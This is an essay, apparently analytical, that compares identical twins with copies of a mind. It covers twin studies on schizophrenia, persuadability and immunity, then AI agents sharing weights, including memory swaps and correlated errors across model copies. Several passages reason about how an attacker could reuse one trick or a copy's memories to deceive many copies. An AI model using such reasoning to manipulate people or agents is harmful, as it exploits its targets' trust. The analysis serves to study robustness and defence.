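The wide range for autism mostly reflects disagreement about the source of identical twins' shared liability, rather than its size. A 2011 study of 192 pairs attributed 38% of the variation in autism spectrum disorder to genes and 58% to the twins' shared environment, 96% in total. A 2017 study of 37,570 pairs attributed 87% to genes. The source would matter little for copied adults, who would share both the original's genes and childhood.

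### What makes one twin ill and not the other

The well twin might have had a better life or a better start in the womb, might lack a harmful mutation, or might have been lucky so far. Twin researchers classify all of these as non-shared environment, but these explanations have different implications for copies.

Differences in life events come closest to what people usually mean by separate experience. The clearest evidence that they matter comes from a Finnish adoption study, described by Henriksen and colleagues, in which researchers rated how disturbed each adoptive family was. Growing up in a badly disturbed family predicted schizophrenia-like disorders in children whose biological mothers had schizophrenia, but not in other adopted children. Children with the same inherited vulnerability therefore did much better in healthy homes. Kringlen reports that in identical pairs, the more introverted,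 submissive, dependent and obsessive twin is usually the one who falls ill, though sometimes it is the apparently healthier one. He adds that nobody had convincingly identified a specific environmental cause.

In *Prenatal origin of schizophrenia in a subgroup of discordant monozygotic twins*, Torrey, Taylor and colleagues examined the childhood histories of 23 discordant identical pairs, in which only one twin had schizophrenia, and found that some pairs had begun to differ before birth. Evidence about complications at birth is mixed. A table published by the American College of Neuropsychopharmacology, ACNP (2000), lists four twin studies. One, with 100 discordant pairs, found more complications in the ill twins, two found no difference, and one found a complicated relationship with family history. Second-born twins face more complications, so they should be ill more often if birth complications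 matter much. Pepper and colleagues found that the ill twin was the second-born in 55% of 73 discordant pairs, which is not significantly more than half.

Later mutations have been hard to find. Imamura and colleagues describe a study of three identical pairs in which only one twin had schizophrenia. A first scan suggested 120 places where one twin had more or fewer copies of a stretch of DNA than the other, but closer checks found no difference. Most researchers now suspect chemical changes that affect how genes work without altering the DNA sequence, though the findings are unconfirmed. Digital copies would be easier to check, since an engineer could compare the two files number by number.

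Chance alone may explain why only one twin has schizophrenia. *A Novel Model of Schizophrenia Age-of-Onset Data* assumes that both twins are equally susceptible and that which one falls ill first is random, so the well twin may simply not have fallen ill yet. However, identical twins who both develop schizophrenia tend to do so at similar ages. *The genetic basis of onset age in schizophrenia*, a review, reports an average correlation of 0.68 between their ages at onset. A twin who is still well twenty years after the other's first episode will therefore probably stay well. The Danish figure of 33% already allows for twins who had not yet reached the age of risk, so later illness cannot account for most of the discordance.

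Identical twins who both become ill may also have different illnesses. *Monozygotic twins with early-onset schizophrenia and late-onset bipolar disorder* (O'Reilly, Torrey and colleagues, 2013) describes a pair assessed at 53. One had developed schizophrenia at 23, and the other developed bipolar disorder much later. A study of schizophrenia alone would count them as one ill twin and one healthy twin.

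### Whether identical twins' surroundings are too alike

Estimates of heritability from twins assume that identical twins are no more alike than fraternal twins in the surroundings that affect the illness. Critics doubt this, because parents, teachers and other children may treat twins who look the same in similar ways. In *A Critical Assessment of the Equal-Environment Assumption of the Twin Method*, Fosse, Joseph and Richardson (2015) focus on bullying, sexual abuse, physical maltreatment, emotional neglect and general trauma, which they consider especially relevant to schizophrenia. They argue that if identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins in their exposure to these, the assumption probably fails and the usual estimate of about 80% for the heritability of schizophrenia is unreliable.

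The objection doesn't change the concordance, as Henriksen and colleagues point out, but it does affect the comparison with copies. If similar treatment after the split makes both twins ill, 33% overstates how often their common start alone would do so, and copies that went on to lead very different lives might fail together less often. Priol and colleagues report an old comparison that points in this direction. Concordance was 78% for identical twins who lived apart and 92% for those who grew up together, though both figures are implausibly high by modern standards.

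Family and adoption studies give estimates of heritability that don't depend on how people treat identical twins. Henriksen and colleagues cite studies in which the children of mothers with schizophrenia had the same risk whether their mothers or adoptive parents raised them. Cardno and colleagues put heritability at about 60% from family and adoption studies, against about 80% from twin studies. They suggest that part of the gap may come from new mutations that arise before the embryo divides, which identical twins share only with each other. Because the twins start life with these mutations in common, 60% is probably too low for them. Even at 60%, the liability model gives a concordance of about 19%, or nineteen times the risk in the general population.

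A related objection is that identical twins often share a placenta, while fraternal twins do not. Priol and colleagues note that disturbances in the womb that affect both twins may be more common in identical pairs and could raise their concordance for nongenetic reasons. A shared placenta can also make twins less alike when one gets more of the blood supply, so its overall effect on concordance is uncertain.

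## Susceptibility to influence in identical twins

Someone who wanted to exploit a workforce of copies would try to influence their judgement, perhaps by telling one that everyone else had already agreed, showing it a misleading figure or winning its trust. Psychologists have measured related tendencies in twins, including how readily they follow a majority, revise a belief, respond to a hypnotist and trust other people. If identical twins are alike in such a tendency, a trick that works on one is more likely to work on the other.

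### Following the majority

*Nurtured to follow the crowd* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of 107 identical and 74 fraternal pairs of twins aged 7 to 19 at schools in Beijing. After some computer tasks, an experimenter took five pens from a box, four with barrels of one colour and one of another, and asked the child to take one as a gift. The researchers treated taking a majority-coloured pen as a sign of conformity. They tested each twin alone and varied the pen colours between the twins in a pair, so that a shared colour preference could not make their results agree.

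The twins made the same kind of choice in 57.0% of identical pairs and 58.1% of fraternal pairs. These figures include pairs where both twins took the majority colour and pairs where both took the odd one out, so they can't be compared with the concordances for schizophrenia, which leave out pairs where both twins are well. About half the children took the majority colour, so two unrelated children would agree about 50% of the time.

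The liability model converts the small excess of agreement over 50% into a correlation, ρ. When each choice has a probability of 1/2, two people agree with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. Across all 181 pairs, agreement was 57.5%, which gives a ρ of about 0.23. Li and colleagues fitted a similar model and attributed 23.2% of the variation to the environment that twins share, essentially none to genes, and the rest to non-shared environment.

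Even this modest resemblance is uncertain. Agreement in 61 of 107 identical pairs is compatible with a true rate from about 48% to 66%, so judging from these pairs alone, identical twins might be no more alike than strangers. Age also explains a little of the resemblance, because twins are always the same age and 59.2% of the children aged 14 to 19 took the majority colour, compared with 42.6% of the younger ones. This difference alone would raise twins' agreement to about 51%.

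It is also unclear how well choosing a pen measures yielding to other people, since the majority consisted of pens and nobody pressed the child to choose one. To check the measure, Li and colleagues gave the same choice to 162 college students. Those who took the odd pen agreed somewhat more that they didn't mind bragging about their talents, which is a weak link to conformity. Some earlier twin studies using questionnaires found conformity to be heritable, though the heritability estimate in one population was only 6%. Li and colleagues suggest repeating the work with the Asch task, in which a volunteer hears several other people give an obviously wrong answer before giving their own.

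### Revising a belief

Vellani, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the heritability of belief formation*, studied how adults respond to information. They recruited 184 identical and 80 fraternal twin pairs, nearly all from the TwinsUK register. Each person read short descriptions of 40 misfortunes, such as burglary and card fraud, and estimated the chance of each happening to them. After each estimate, they saw how often the event happened to people of similar age, location and circumstances. They then estimated all 40 again without the statistics. On average, their answers moved about 7 percentage points towards the figures they had seen.

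The size of this movement correlated at 0.32 between identical twins and 0.10 between fraternal twins. Doubling the difference between these correlations, a common shortcut, suggests a heritability of 44%. But Vellani and colleagues fitted a model to the same data that estimated heritability at 13%, with an uncertainty range from zero to 28%, and attributed the other 87% to non-shared environment. Genes are the only source of resemblance between twins in that model, so it implies that identical twins correlate at only about 0.13. The two estimates probably differ because the analyses adjust for the twins' other answers in different ways.

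The correlations for identical and fraternal twins are both imprecise. Vellani and colleagues give narrow ranges around them, 0.30 to 0.34 for identical twins and 0.03 to 0.16 for fraternal twins, based on 10,000 random swaps of which twin in each pair counted as first. These ranges show how much the arbitrary labelling matters, but not how much the result would vary with a different sample of twins. With this many pairs, the usual calculation gives ranges of about 0.18 to 0.44 for identical twins and −0.12 to 0.31 for fraternal twins, which overlap. Vellani and colleagues acknowledge that the study had little power to detect a genetic effect on belief change.

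Identical twins were more alike in some of the things that influence a belief than in their readiness to change their minds. Their ratings of how vividly they could imagine each event correlated at 0.47, their ratings of how bad it would be at 0.39, and their first estimates, made before they saw any statistics, at 0.34. People also thought a misfortune more likely when they could picture it vividly, so a persuader who makes a threat vivid may be relying on something identical twins share more closely.

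The statistics in this experiment were true, so the volunteers who moved furthest towards them were mostly responding sensibly. Their readiness to revise their beliefs would be a vulnerability only if the source were lying.

### Responding to a hypnotist

The strongest reported resemblance comes from research on hypnosis. According to *How is hypnosis measured?*, a page on Hypnosis and Suggestion, a website about hypnosis research, a hypnotist usually starts with an induction meant to bring on a hypnotised state. The hypnotist then makes a series of test suggestions, such as that the person's arm is getting lighter and beginning to float upwards. People pass that item if their arm rises and the movement feels involuntary. About 10% of people score high on these tests, 10% score low and the rest fall in between.

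The same page gives the results of Morgan's twin study, *The heritability of hypnotic susceptibility in twins* (1973). Susceptibility correlated at 0.52 to 0.63 between identical twins and 0.08 to 0.18 between fraternal twins. The gap is surprisingly wide, since doubling it gives a heritability of at least 68%, which is higher than the correlation between identical twins. Susceptibility may depend on particular combinations of genes, which fraternal twins seldom both inherit. Copies would keep any such combination intact. The gap might also be due to chance, or to identical twins being treated more alike, an objection that critics raise against twin studies of schizophrenia.

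Later evidence conflicts with Morgan's. When Hungarian researchers hypnotised twins, siblings, and parents with their children, identical twins gave similar accounts of their interaction with the hypnotist, but their susceptibility scores were not as similar. Genetic studies have not settled the matter either. *The genetics of hypnotizability* (Markovits, 2025) reviews research on a gene whose variants change dopamine levels in the brain. Some studies found that people with one copy of each variant were the most hypnotisable, some found that people with two copies of the same variant were, and others found no link.

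Hypnotic susceptibility seems to be a lasting trait. In *On the degree of stability of measured hypnotizability over a 25-year period* (1989), researchers retested 50 people 25 years after they had first taken the Stanford scale, a standard 12-item test, as students. Their new scores correlated at 0.71 with the originals, and the typical person's score had changed by one point. But some researchers argue that susceptibility stays stable only if nobody tries to change it. They report that training can alter it, though they disagree about how much.

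These scores are an imperfect guide to shared weakness. Two people can each pass six of the twelve items without passing any of the same ones, so twins with equal scores may respond to different suggestions. Being easy to hypnotise is also different from being gullible, and *Hypnosis and Suggestion* lists agreeableness among the traits that do not correlate with hypnotisability.

### Trusting other people

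Confidence tricks depend on trust, and *Genetic Influences Are Virtually Absent for Trust* (Van Lange, Vinkhuyzen and Posthuma, 2014) found that identical twins barely resemble each other in how trusting they are. The study sampled 1,012 Dutch twins, siblings, parents, spouses and children from 264 families. One short questionnaire measured trust in others, with statements such as "I completely trust most other people", and another measured how far people believed that others trusted them.

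Van Lange and colleagues estimated heritability at 5% for trust in others and 13% for the belief that others trust oneself, neither significantly different from zero. Using only twins, they would have estimated 16% and 17%. Including other relatives lowered the estimates because people who shared more genes were not consistently more alike. Spouses' scores correlated at 0.10 on the first questionnaire and 0.19 on the second, about as strongly as identical twins' scores did.

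Earlier studies had found somewhat higher heritability for trust. Van Lange and colleagues cite work by Sturgis and colleagues on people aged 17 to 33, in which heritability exceeded 20% for some judgements related to trust but was 14% for the belief that people take advantage of others. They also cite an experiment by Cesarini and colleagues that used a trust game, in which one player decides how much money to hand to another, who may keep it all. Heritability in that experiment was 10% to 20%, though Van Lange and colleagues note that handing over money may also depend on a taste for risk or a wish to cooperate. They put the heritability of giving, risk-taking and various political attitudes at roughly 20% to 30%.

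The disagreement is about a fairly small genetic contribution. Even on the higher estimates, most of the variation in trust between people comes from something other than genes. Van Lange and colleagues suspect that it comes from people's experiences of how others behave, at school, at work or in the news.

However, people's experiences depend partly on what they start with. In the same Dutch sample, researchers had estimated a heritability of 52% for leisure activities, 36% for social networks and 29% for life events. Identical twins seem to seek out or provoke some of the same experiences without anyone arranging it. Copies with free time and a choice of friends would presumably do so too, which would slow their divergence. They would have less opportunity to do this if an employer assigned them to different work.

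### The four tendencies side by side

The liability model makes correlations from such different tests easier to compare. If each tendency follows a bell curve, the model converts each correlation into the chance that an identical twin is among the most susceptible 10% of people if the other twin is. If twins were no more alike than strangers, that chance would be 10%.

| Tendency | Correlation between identical twins | Correlation between fraternal twins | Chance that the other identical twin is also in the top tenth |
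|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the majority pen (from the agreement rates of Li and colleagues) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 18% |
| Revising a belief (Vellani and colleagues) | 0.32 | 0.10 | 23% |
| Responding to hypnosis (Morgan's figures, from Hypnosis and Suggestion) | 0.52–0.63 | 0.08–0.18 | 34–41% |
| Trusting others (Van Lange and colleagues) | 0.16 | Less than half of 0.16 | 16% |

If the fitted model of belief change is right and the true correlation is 0.13, the 23% falls to 14%. Hypnosis is the only case in which knowing one twin's susceptibility would help a persuader much with the other, but its figures are the oldest and a later study suggests the opposite.

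### Correcting for unreliable measures

All these correlations understate how alike the twins really are, because no test measures a tendency perfectly. Each person's score combines a true level with an error, such as a misread question or a passing mood. The errors of two twins have nothing to do with each other, so they add nothing to what the twins' scores have in common. But they do widen the spread of scores, which dilutes the correlation:

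observed correlation = true correlation × reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Researchers often estimate it by giving the same people the same test twice. Van Lange and colleagues tested 59 people twice, two months apart, and scores for the belief that others trust oneself correlated at only 0.53. Identical twins' scores correlated at about 0.17, and dividing by 0.53 to correct for unreliability raises this to 0.32. For trust in others, the reliability was 0.76, and the same correction raises the twin correlation from 0.16 to 0.21.

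The reliability of 0.53 was estimated from only 59 people, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.32 to 0.69, and the corrected correlation anywhere from 0.25 to 0.54. Van Lange and colleagues conclude that measurement error could not explain the large part of the variation that relatives don't share. That seems right for trust in others, where error would account for at most 24 of the 90 percentage points. On the second questionnaire, error could account for 47 of the 86 points, more than half.

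With the 25-year figure of 0.71 as the reliability, the same correction would raise the hypnosis correlations to between 0.73 and 0.89. That overcorrects, because it treats every change as error, and some people's susceptibility may really have changed in 25 years. The pen results can't be corrected without knowing how often a child who took the odd-coloured pen would do so again. A single choice between two colours is probably very unreliable, so Li and colleagues may have missed a real resemblance between identical twins.

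The corrected figure is the better estimate of how similar two twins' dispositions are, but the uncorrected figure is closer to what an attacker with one attempt at each twin would find, because moods and misreadings would also affect those attempts.

### From twins to copies

How closely people's scores match when they are tested twice is also evidence about copies. Copies of an adult would share the past experiences that make twins differ, so two months after the split, each copy should resemble the original about as closely as people resemble who they were two months earlier.

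Two copies would resemble each other slightly less than a person resembles their earlier self, because both copies would have changed. If the retest correlation were below 1 entirely because of measurement error, two copies' scores for trust in others would still correlate at 0.76 after two months. If it were below 1 entirely because of real change, and the copies changed independently, their scores would correlate at 0.76 × 0.76, or 0.58. Both figures are far above the 0.16 for identical twins. The same reasoning gives a correlation of 0.50 to 0.71 for hypnotic susceptibility 25 years after the split, compared with Morgan's 0.52 to 0.63 for identical twins.

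The higher end of the range is more plausible for hypnosis. The correlation between scores was 0.64 over the first ten years, 0.82 over the next fifteen and 0.71 over all 25. Steady drift would have made the 25-year correlation the lowest, so measurement error probably explains much of the shortfall from a perfect correlation. These estimates assume that nobody retrained the copies and that their lives were about as varied as those of the people in the studies.

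Persuaders also use more than general susceptibility. No one in these studies tried to cheat the twins or talk them into acting against their interests, and people who do that for a living often rely on particular memories. Suppose a retired nurse receives a letter that names the ward where she trained and a colleague she let down there, and asks for money for the colleague's funeral. Her identical twin, a carpenter, might be just as soft-hearted but would have no reason to pay. A copy made from the nurse last week would remember the ward and feel the same guilt.

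The belief study gives some evidence that specific memories matter. Vellani and colleagues found that people thought a misfortune more likely to happen to them if they had experienced it before or knew of it from friends, family or the media. These links held when the researchers accounted for how vividly people imagined the event. Copies would begin with the same history of misfortunes and so the same expectations, whereas twins in their fifties have had decades to build up different histories and expectations.

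A copy defrauded after the split might be more careful about the next request for money. But it would still remember the colleague, so a different appeal to the same guilt might work.

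## Identical twins' immune systems after different infections

In 1846 measles reached the Faroe Islands, 65 years after the last epidemic there. The Danish physician Peter Panum studied the outbreak and questioned the oldest islanders. None of those who had caught measles in the earlier epidemic caught it again, according to Hektoen International (2021), a journal of medical history and culture. If identical twins had been born on the islands in 1775 and only one had caught measles as a child, both would have been 71 in 1846, with the same genes, but only the twin who had never had measles would have been at risk of catching it.

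Identical twins differ in how readily they trust people or follow a majority, but psychologists have seldom been able to identify the experiences responsible. Researchers can often trace differences in twins' immune systems to particular infections, and a single infection can remove a vulnerability from one twin while leaving it in the other.

### How an infection leaves protection behind

Two kinds of white blood cell, B cells and T cells, remember germs. Each cell carries a receptor that the body assembles partly at random, so a person has a great variety of receptors before meeting any particular germ. When a virus arrives, the few B cells whose receptors happen to fit it become active. *Immune Imprinting and Implications for COVID-19*, a 2023 review, describes how these cells gather in a temporary structure called a germinal centre, divide every four to six hours and mutate the genes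 for their receptors. The cells that bind the virus best outcompete the others and survive. Some become plasma cells, which release their receptors into the blood as antibodies. Others become memory B cells, which, as *Human IgM–expressing memory B cells* explains, can respond quickly if the virus returns and can mutate again to fit a modified version of it. T cells also multiply, and although most die after the infection, a small fraction survive as memory cells.

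Because T cell receptors are assembled randomly, identical twins exposed to the same germ learn to recognise it with mostly different cells. In *Precise tracking of vaccine-responding T cell clones reveals convergent and personalized response*, Pogorelyy, Minervina and colleagues (2018) gave three pairs of identical twins the yellow fever vaccine and found 600 to 1,700 different T cell receptors responding in each person. Most of these receptors appeared in only one person, though twins had more in common than unrelated people did.

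Identical twins can still end up with similar protection. *Antibody levels following vaccination against SARS-CoV-2*, a British study, compared people's antibody levels after their third COVID-19 vaccination. The typical difference was 5,000 units between identical twins, 6,800 between fraternal twins and 7,900 between unrelated people. Identical twins therefore differed by nearly two-thirds as much as unrelated people, despite having the same genes and the same number of doses.

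### Blood measurements in 105 pairs of twins

Brodin, Jojic and colleagues (2015), in *Variation in the human immune system is largely driven by non-heritable influences*, took blood from 78 identical and 27 fraternal pairs of healthy twins aged 8 to 82. They analysed 204 measures: the proportions of 72 types of immune cell, the levels of 43 proteins, and 89 readings of signals inside cells, some taken with the cells at rest and some after stimulation.

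Non-heritable influences accounted for more than half the variation in 77% of the measures, and more than 80% of it in 58%. The study was too small to distinguish a heritability below 20% from zero, so some of that 58% may have a modest genetic component. Brodin and colleagues tested the same control samples at least 17 times and subtracted the variation that came from the laboratory.

The researchers then looked at cytomegalovirus, a common virus that stays in the body for life and rarely troubles healthy people. In 16 identical pairs only one twin carried it, and in 26 pairs neither did. Twins were less alike in 119 of the 204 measures when only one of them was a carrier. If that count includes drops in correlation of any size, it is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a drop in about half the measures. The large drops for certain T cells are better evidence. Such an effect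 is plausible because about a tenth of a carrier's T cells may target this virus.

Age might also explain part of the result, because older people are more likely to have caught cytomegalovirus and older twins are less alike. Yan, Maecker and colleagues (2021), in *Aging and CMV discordance are associated with increased immune diversity*, reanalysed 23 of the identical pairs. They compared five pairs in which only one twin carried the virus with eight in which neither did. The two groups had almost the same mix of younger and middle-aged pairs, but twins in the first group were less alike in several kinds of T cell. This makes age a less likely explanation. However, five pairs are very few, and the study isn't an independent confirmation because its pairs came from the original sample.

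Yan and colleagues also calculated how much pairs of people differed across 41 cell types. The difference grew with age about half as fast between identical twins as between unrelated people of similar age (slopes of 0.33 and 0.61). Twins' immune systems became less alike, but their common start kept them more alike than those of unrelated people.

### Studies that find a larger genetic part

The main evidence against Brodin and colleagues comes from a study of 497 British women, nearly all of them in twin pairs. Mangino, Roederer and colleagues (2017), in *Innate and adaptive immune traits are differentially affected*, analysed 23,394 immune traits and described 76% of them as predominantly heritable. The two studies used different standards, so this figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 77%, which it appears to reverse. Mangino and colleagues counted a trait as predominantly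 heritable if its best-fitting model included any genetic influence. In 22% of the traits, the genetic share averaged only 40%.

The ranges that Mangino and colleagues report suggest that roughly 40% to 60% of their traits would meet the stricter standard of more than half the variation, compared with 23% in the earlier study. The gap is smaller than the headlines imply, but it is still large. Part of it may come from the choice of traits. Mangino and colleagues started with 89,051 traits and kept those they could measure robustly, nearly all of which were proportions of cells. They did not test how the women responded to a germ or vaccine.

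The identical twins in this study were 62 years old on average, and their immune traits still correlated at 0.61, so decades of separate infections probably don't erase most of the resemblance. Some of the resemblance came from a shared childhood. For about a quarter of the traits, the best model had no genetic part, and shared surroundings accounted for an average of 43% of the variation. Mangino and colleagues think that infections, diet and microbes in the family home had effects that lasted into old age.

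Baxter and Hodgkin (2015), in *No luck replicating the immune response in twins*, find it odd that most immune measurements should have so little heritability when autoimmune diseases such as type 1 diabetes and lupus have a heritability of around 80%. They point out that Brodin and colleagues studied only healthy people and sampled each twin once, although many measures fluctuate within a person. They also suspect that blood is a poor guide, since most immune activity takes place in the tissues and lymph organs. Comparing twins' cell counts might therefore not reveal whether they are equally protected against a virus.

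### First encounters and later ones

Studies of infection itself avoid that problem, and *Understanding Heritable Variation Among Hosts in Infectious Diseases* (Smatti, Yassine and colleagues, 2025) reviews many of them. When one twin had paralytic polio, the other also had it in 36% of identical pairs and 6% of fraternal pairs. The figures were 35% and 4% for chronic hepatitis B, and 33% and 14% for tuberculosis in a careful British survey. A later analysis found that close contact between twins mattered more than heredity for tuberculosis. Identical twins more often lived together, so they were more likely to infect each other. Even so, the polio and hepatitis figures suggest that identical twins share a good deal of their vulnerability to a germ neither has met before.

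Vaccines are a cleaner test because everyone receives a known exposure. Brodin and colleagues set their own results for seasonal flu vaccines beside earlier twin studies:

| Vaccine | Age at vaccination | Heritability of the antibody response |
|---|---|---|
| Measles | 1–6 years | 89% |
| Hepatitis B | Under 1 year | 77% and 91% (two studies) |
| Tetanus | Under 1 year | 44% |
| Hepatitis B | 18–65 years | 61% |
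| Hepatitis A | 18–65 years | 36% |
| Seasonal flu | 12–82 years | None detected (below 20%) |

Age alone does not explain the pattern, since adults' responses to the hepatitis vaccines were clearly heritable. Most adults have been exposed to flu many times, through infection or vaccination, while few in these studies would have been exposed to hepatitis. Brodin and colleagues therefore suspect that a person's history with flu outweighs genetic influence. Their evidence is preliminary because they had only 27 fraternal pairs, and the result was the same when they left out people who already had plenty of flu antibodies, though memory cells could still have played a role.

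On this reading, genetically identical people respond most alike to a pathogen that is new to both of them, and their responses differ once one of them has been exposed to it.

### Meeting the threat and living a different life

The twins in the Faroes example would have spent 65 years in different households, and perhaps in different trades, but those differences would not have protected the second twin from measles. The best recent evidence on how way of life affects antibodies comes from unrelated people. Olin, Pou and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic and genetic factors shape the epitope specificity*, tested the blood of 1,212 healthy adults for antibodies to 97,978 fragments of viruses. In 900 of them, they looked for links between these antibodies and 108 facts about income, habits, medical history and health. Only smoking had a strong link. Smokers had more antibodies to some fragments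 of common-cold viruses, and former smokers resembled people who had never smoked.

Where people had grown up made a much larger difference. The other 312 volunteers lived in Belgium, but 100 had been born in Central Africa and had arrived about two and a half years earlier on average. The two groups reacted about equally to Epstein–Barr virus, which causes glandular fever, but to different parts of it. Those born in Africa more often had antibodies to a strain common there. Adjusting for genetic variants linked to antibodies barely changed the differences between the groups, so Olin and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the viruses each group had been exposed to.

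People's different lives therefore affect their immunity largely through the germs they encounter, though this is an inference, because nobody recorded which viruses the volunteers had been exposed to. Age, sex, smoking and genes together explained only about 7% of the variation in antibodies. The rest must include the effects of each person's own infections as well as measurement error.

An inherited flaw in the immune system can also persist through a long separation. *Monozygotic Twins Concordant for Common Variable Immunodeficiency* describes identical twins with a disorder in which the body makes too few antibodies. They had lived apart since the age of 25, with different jobs and families, yet at 50 their immune profiles were very similar. This is one pair, and in another pair only one twin had the disorder. But their case shows a difficulty that measles does not, because the flaw is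 in the system that would otherwise learn from infections.

For copies of a digital mind, this suggests asking which attacks each copy has faced rather than how much its work has differed. For example, the copied accountant in payroll could spend a year there without becoming any less likely to obey a fake message from the director.

Protection spreads a little beyond the original threat. *Recruitment of naive CD4+ T cells by the recombinant zoster vaccine* reports that, in a shingles vaccine trial, people in the placebo group who had previously caught herpes simplex, a related virus, seemed less likely to develop shingles. The spread can be narrow for flu, where antibodies from one infection protect against the same strain but also favour mutated versions that escape them, according to *Memory Cells in Infection and Autoimmunity*, a 2025 review. Olin and colleagues found that older people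 had more antibodies to a stable part of the flu virus and fewer to the part that changes fastest. Many encounters with varied forms of one threat may therefore leave a broader defence than a single encounter.

Surviving one infection can also make others more dangerous. Measles temporarily suppresses the immune system, leaving people more vulnerable to other infections. This may help explain the high death toll on a Pacific island that *Extreme mortality during a historical measles outbreak on Rotuma* examines. The evidence on cytomegalovirus is mixed. Yan and colleagues cite experiments in which high doses of the virus weakened mice's defences against other viruses, and a study in which human carriers kept more of the protection they got from a flu vaccine.

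### Where minds and networks differ

An infection itself triggers the immune system to make new receptors, test them against the invader and store the successful ones. A deceived mind, by contrast, may never find out, in which case it can't learn from the deception. A neural network with fixed weights does not change when an attack succeeds. Engineers can train it on examples of the attack, or against a behaviour planted in it, but they first have to know what to train against.

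New immune memories sit mostly in their own cells, so a person can become immune to measles without losing immunity to mumps. A neural network has no such separation, because its skills and weaknesses share the same weights. Human habits are probably somewhere in between. Someone cheated by a caller may become wary of similar calls, become wary of everyone, or blame bad luck and change nothing.

Brodin and colleagues predict, but did not test, that non-heritable influences strongly shape the nervous system, as they do the immune system, because both have to adapt to their surroundings. They may well be right about how much brains change, but adapting does not necessarily make a person safer. For example, a clerk whose manager praises fast payments may adapt by checking fewer invoices.

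Copies have one advantage over twins. People can't pass on their immunity, apart from the antibodies a mother gives her baby, but an employer could prepare every copy for a known trick by showing them all a harmless version, much as a doctor vaccinates a whole school.

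## AI agents with the same weights and different memories

An AI agent usually stores what it learns as text, because companies mostly run agents as copies of one model whose weights no longer change. Copies that differ only in this text have the shallowest kind of separate experience, and the easiest to study. Researchers can start the same agent ten times or give one agent another's memories, and they could do neither with human twins.

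### How an agent's memory works

Agents store and look up memories in different ways. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that handles email for a medical practice. After each task, its software saves an entry, either word for word or as a summary. When the next email arrives, the software searches for similar entries, sometimes favouring recent ones, and adds a few to the model's context alongside the standing instructions. Some agents don't use this kind of search, such as OpenClaw, which runs on the user's own computer and keeps its memory in plain text files that it reads and edits directly.

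### Exchanging memories

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) put fifty agents, all running on the model Qwen3.5-122B, into a closed social world with a public feed, private messages and group workspaces. Each agent had a persona (a fixed written description of a character) and wrote its own memories. The researchers gave the agents no task. They ran the world ten times from the same start, for 700 hours in total, so every agent had ten copies with separate histories.

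In each of the ten worlds, most pairs of agents stopped talking and a few kept in regular contact. The same pairs tended to re-form across worlds. Pairs that lasted in five or more worlds were 2.7 times as common as the agents' general sociability would predict. Identical twins also tend to end up with similar social lives. But the recurrence of pairs was established for only one combination of model and personas.

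They then added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona and exchanged its memories with those of ordinary agents. Across 105 personality measures, an ordinary agent with the authoritarian's memories moved about 60% of the way towards the authoritarian. Exchanging personas instead of memories moved agents slightly less. Similarly, in Tallam's smaller experiment, about two-thirds of a change in style persisted through the agent's memories alone.

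Days of notes can therefore change an agent as much as its written character does. The effect was this strong partly because the authoritarian had written the notes, which made them partly a second description of the same character. All twenty exchanges used this one extreme donor, and a customer-service agent's notes would presumably have a weaker effect. A personality test also can't show whether two agents would make the same mistakes.

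### Whether copies make the same mistakes

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) measured how often copies of a model fail together before they have had any separate experience. The test used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players learn about their own cards from one another's hints. Each player secretly followed one of two conventions for reading hints, and the models had to infer which one from the opening moves.

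Claude Opus 5.5 misread 11% of the players who had received a hint. Three copies all misread the same player 9% of the time, compared with the 0.15% expected if their errors were independent. The formula that subtracts chance from concordance gives a correlation of at least 0.75 between the errors of two copies, more than twice the figure for schizophrenia in identical twins. Much of this correlation reflects players whose moves would mislead almost any reader. In teams of different Claude models, all the members still failed together 7.5% of the time, although they were individually wrong more often, at 17%.

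When copies received no hint, most guessed whichever convention the instructions listed first. Beaumaster and Schrater varied the context slightly by giving half of each team's copies instructions with the labels swapped, which broke up the shared guess. Those teams still did worse than teams with independent errors in all 12 comparisons, though only three of the gaps were statistically significant.

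Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, separated the effects of personas and models. Teams of 2 to 16 agents answered questions from seven tests by majority vote. In some teams, each agent had its own persona, such as an expert mathematician or a careful logician. Other teams mixed three small models. The researchers also compared the wording of the agents' answers to estimate how many distinct lines of reasoning each team produced.

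| Team | Best accuracy across the seven tests | Accuracy on ARC (school science questions) | Distinct lines of reasoning on ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, same instructions | 65.5% | 81.3% | 1.20 |
| One model, different personas | 66.0% | 81.5% | 1.35 |
| Different models, same instructions | 71.5% | 83.8% | 1.25 |
| Different models and personas | 76.9% | 87.5% | 1.52 |

Personas made the answers sound more different from one another than using different models did, but they barely improved the vote. A manager reading transcripts from nine copies with nine personas might conclude that nine separate minds had checked the work.

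Mixing models may help less than the table implies. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models made rough numerical estimates, and errors correlated at 0.906 between two answers from one model and 0.591 between answers from different models. At those correlations, averaging thirty copies of one model is equivalent to averaging about 1.10 independent agents, and averaging thirty agents with different models is equivalent to averaging about 1.65. None of the mixed teams, 4,928 on each of three sets of questions and 3,458 on a fourth, was significantly better than the best single-model team. Yang and colleagues compared mixed teams with the average single-model team, which is easier to beat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that two different models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong, and that more accurate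 models had more errors in common.

### When a persona does make a difference

In *Social Chain of Thought* (Coburn, Sanner and Silver, 2026), one model played a panel of medical specialists. The agents' errors correlated at 0.690 when they had the same persona and 0.648 when they had different ones. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) tested an advocate, a domain expert and a sceptic, all on one model. The advocate's and expert's errors correlated at 0.67 to 0.93, depending on the test. The sceptic's errors correlated with the advocate's at only 0.29 and 0.38 on two harder tests, but remained closely correlated with the advocate's on two others. A job title may change little beyond the model's vocabulary, whereas an instruction to doubt changes what the model does with the evidence.

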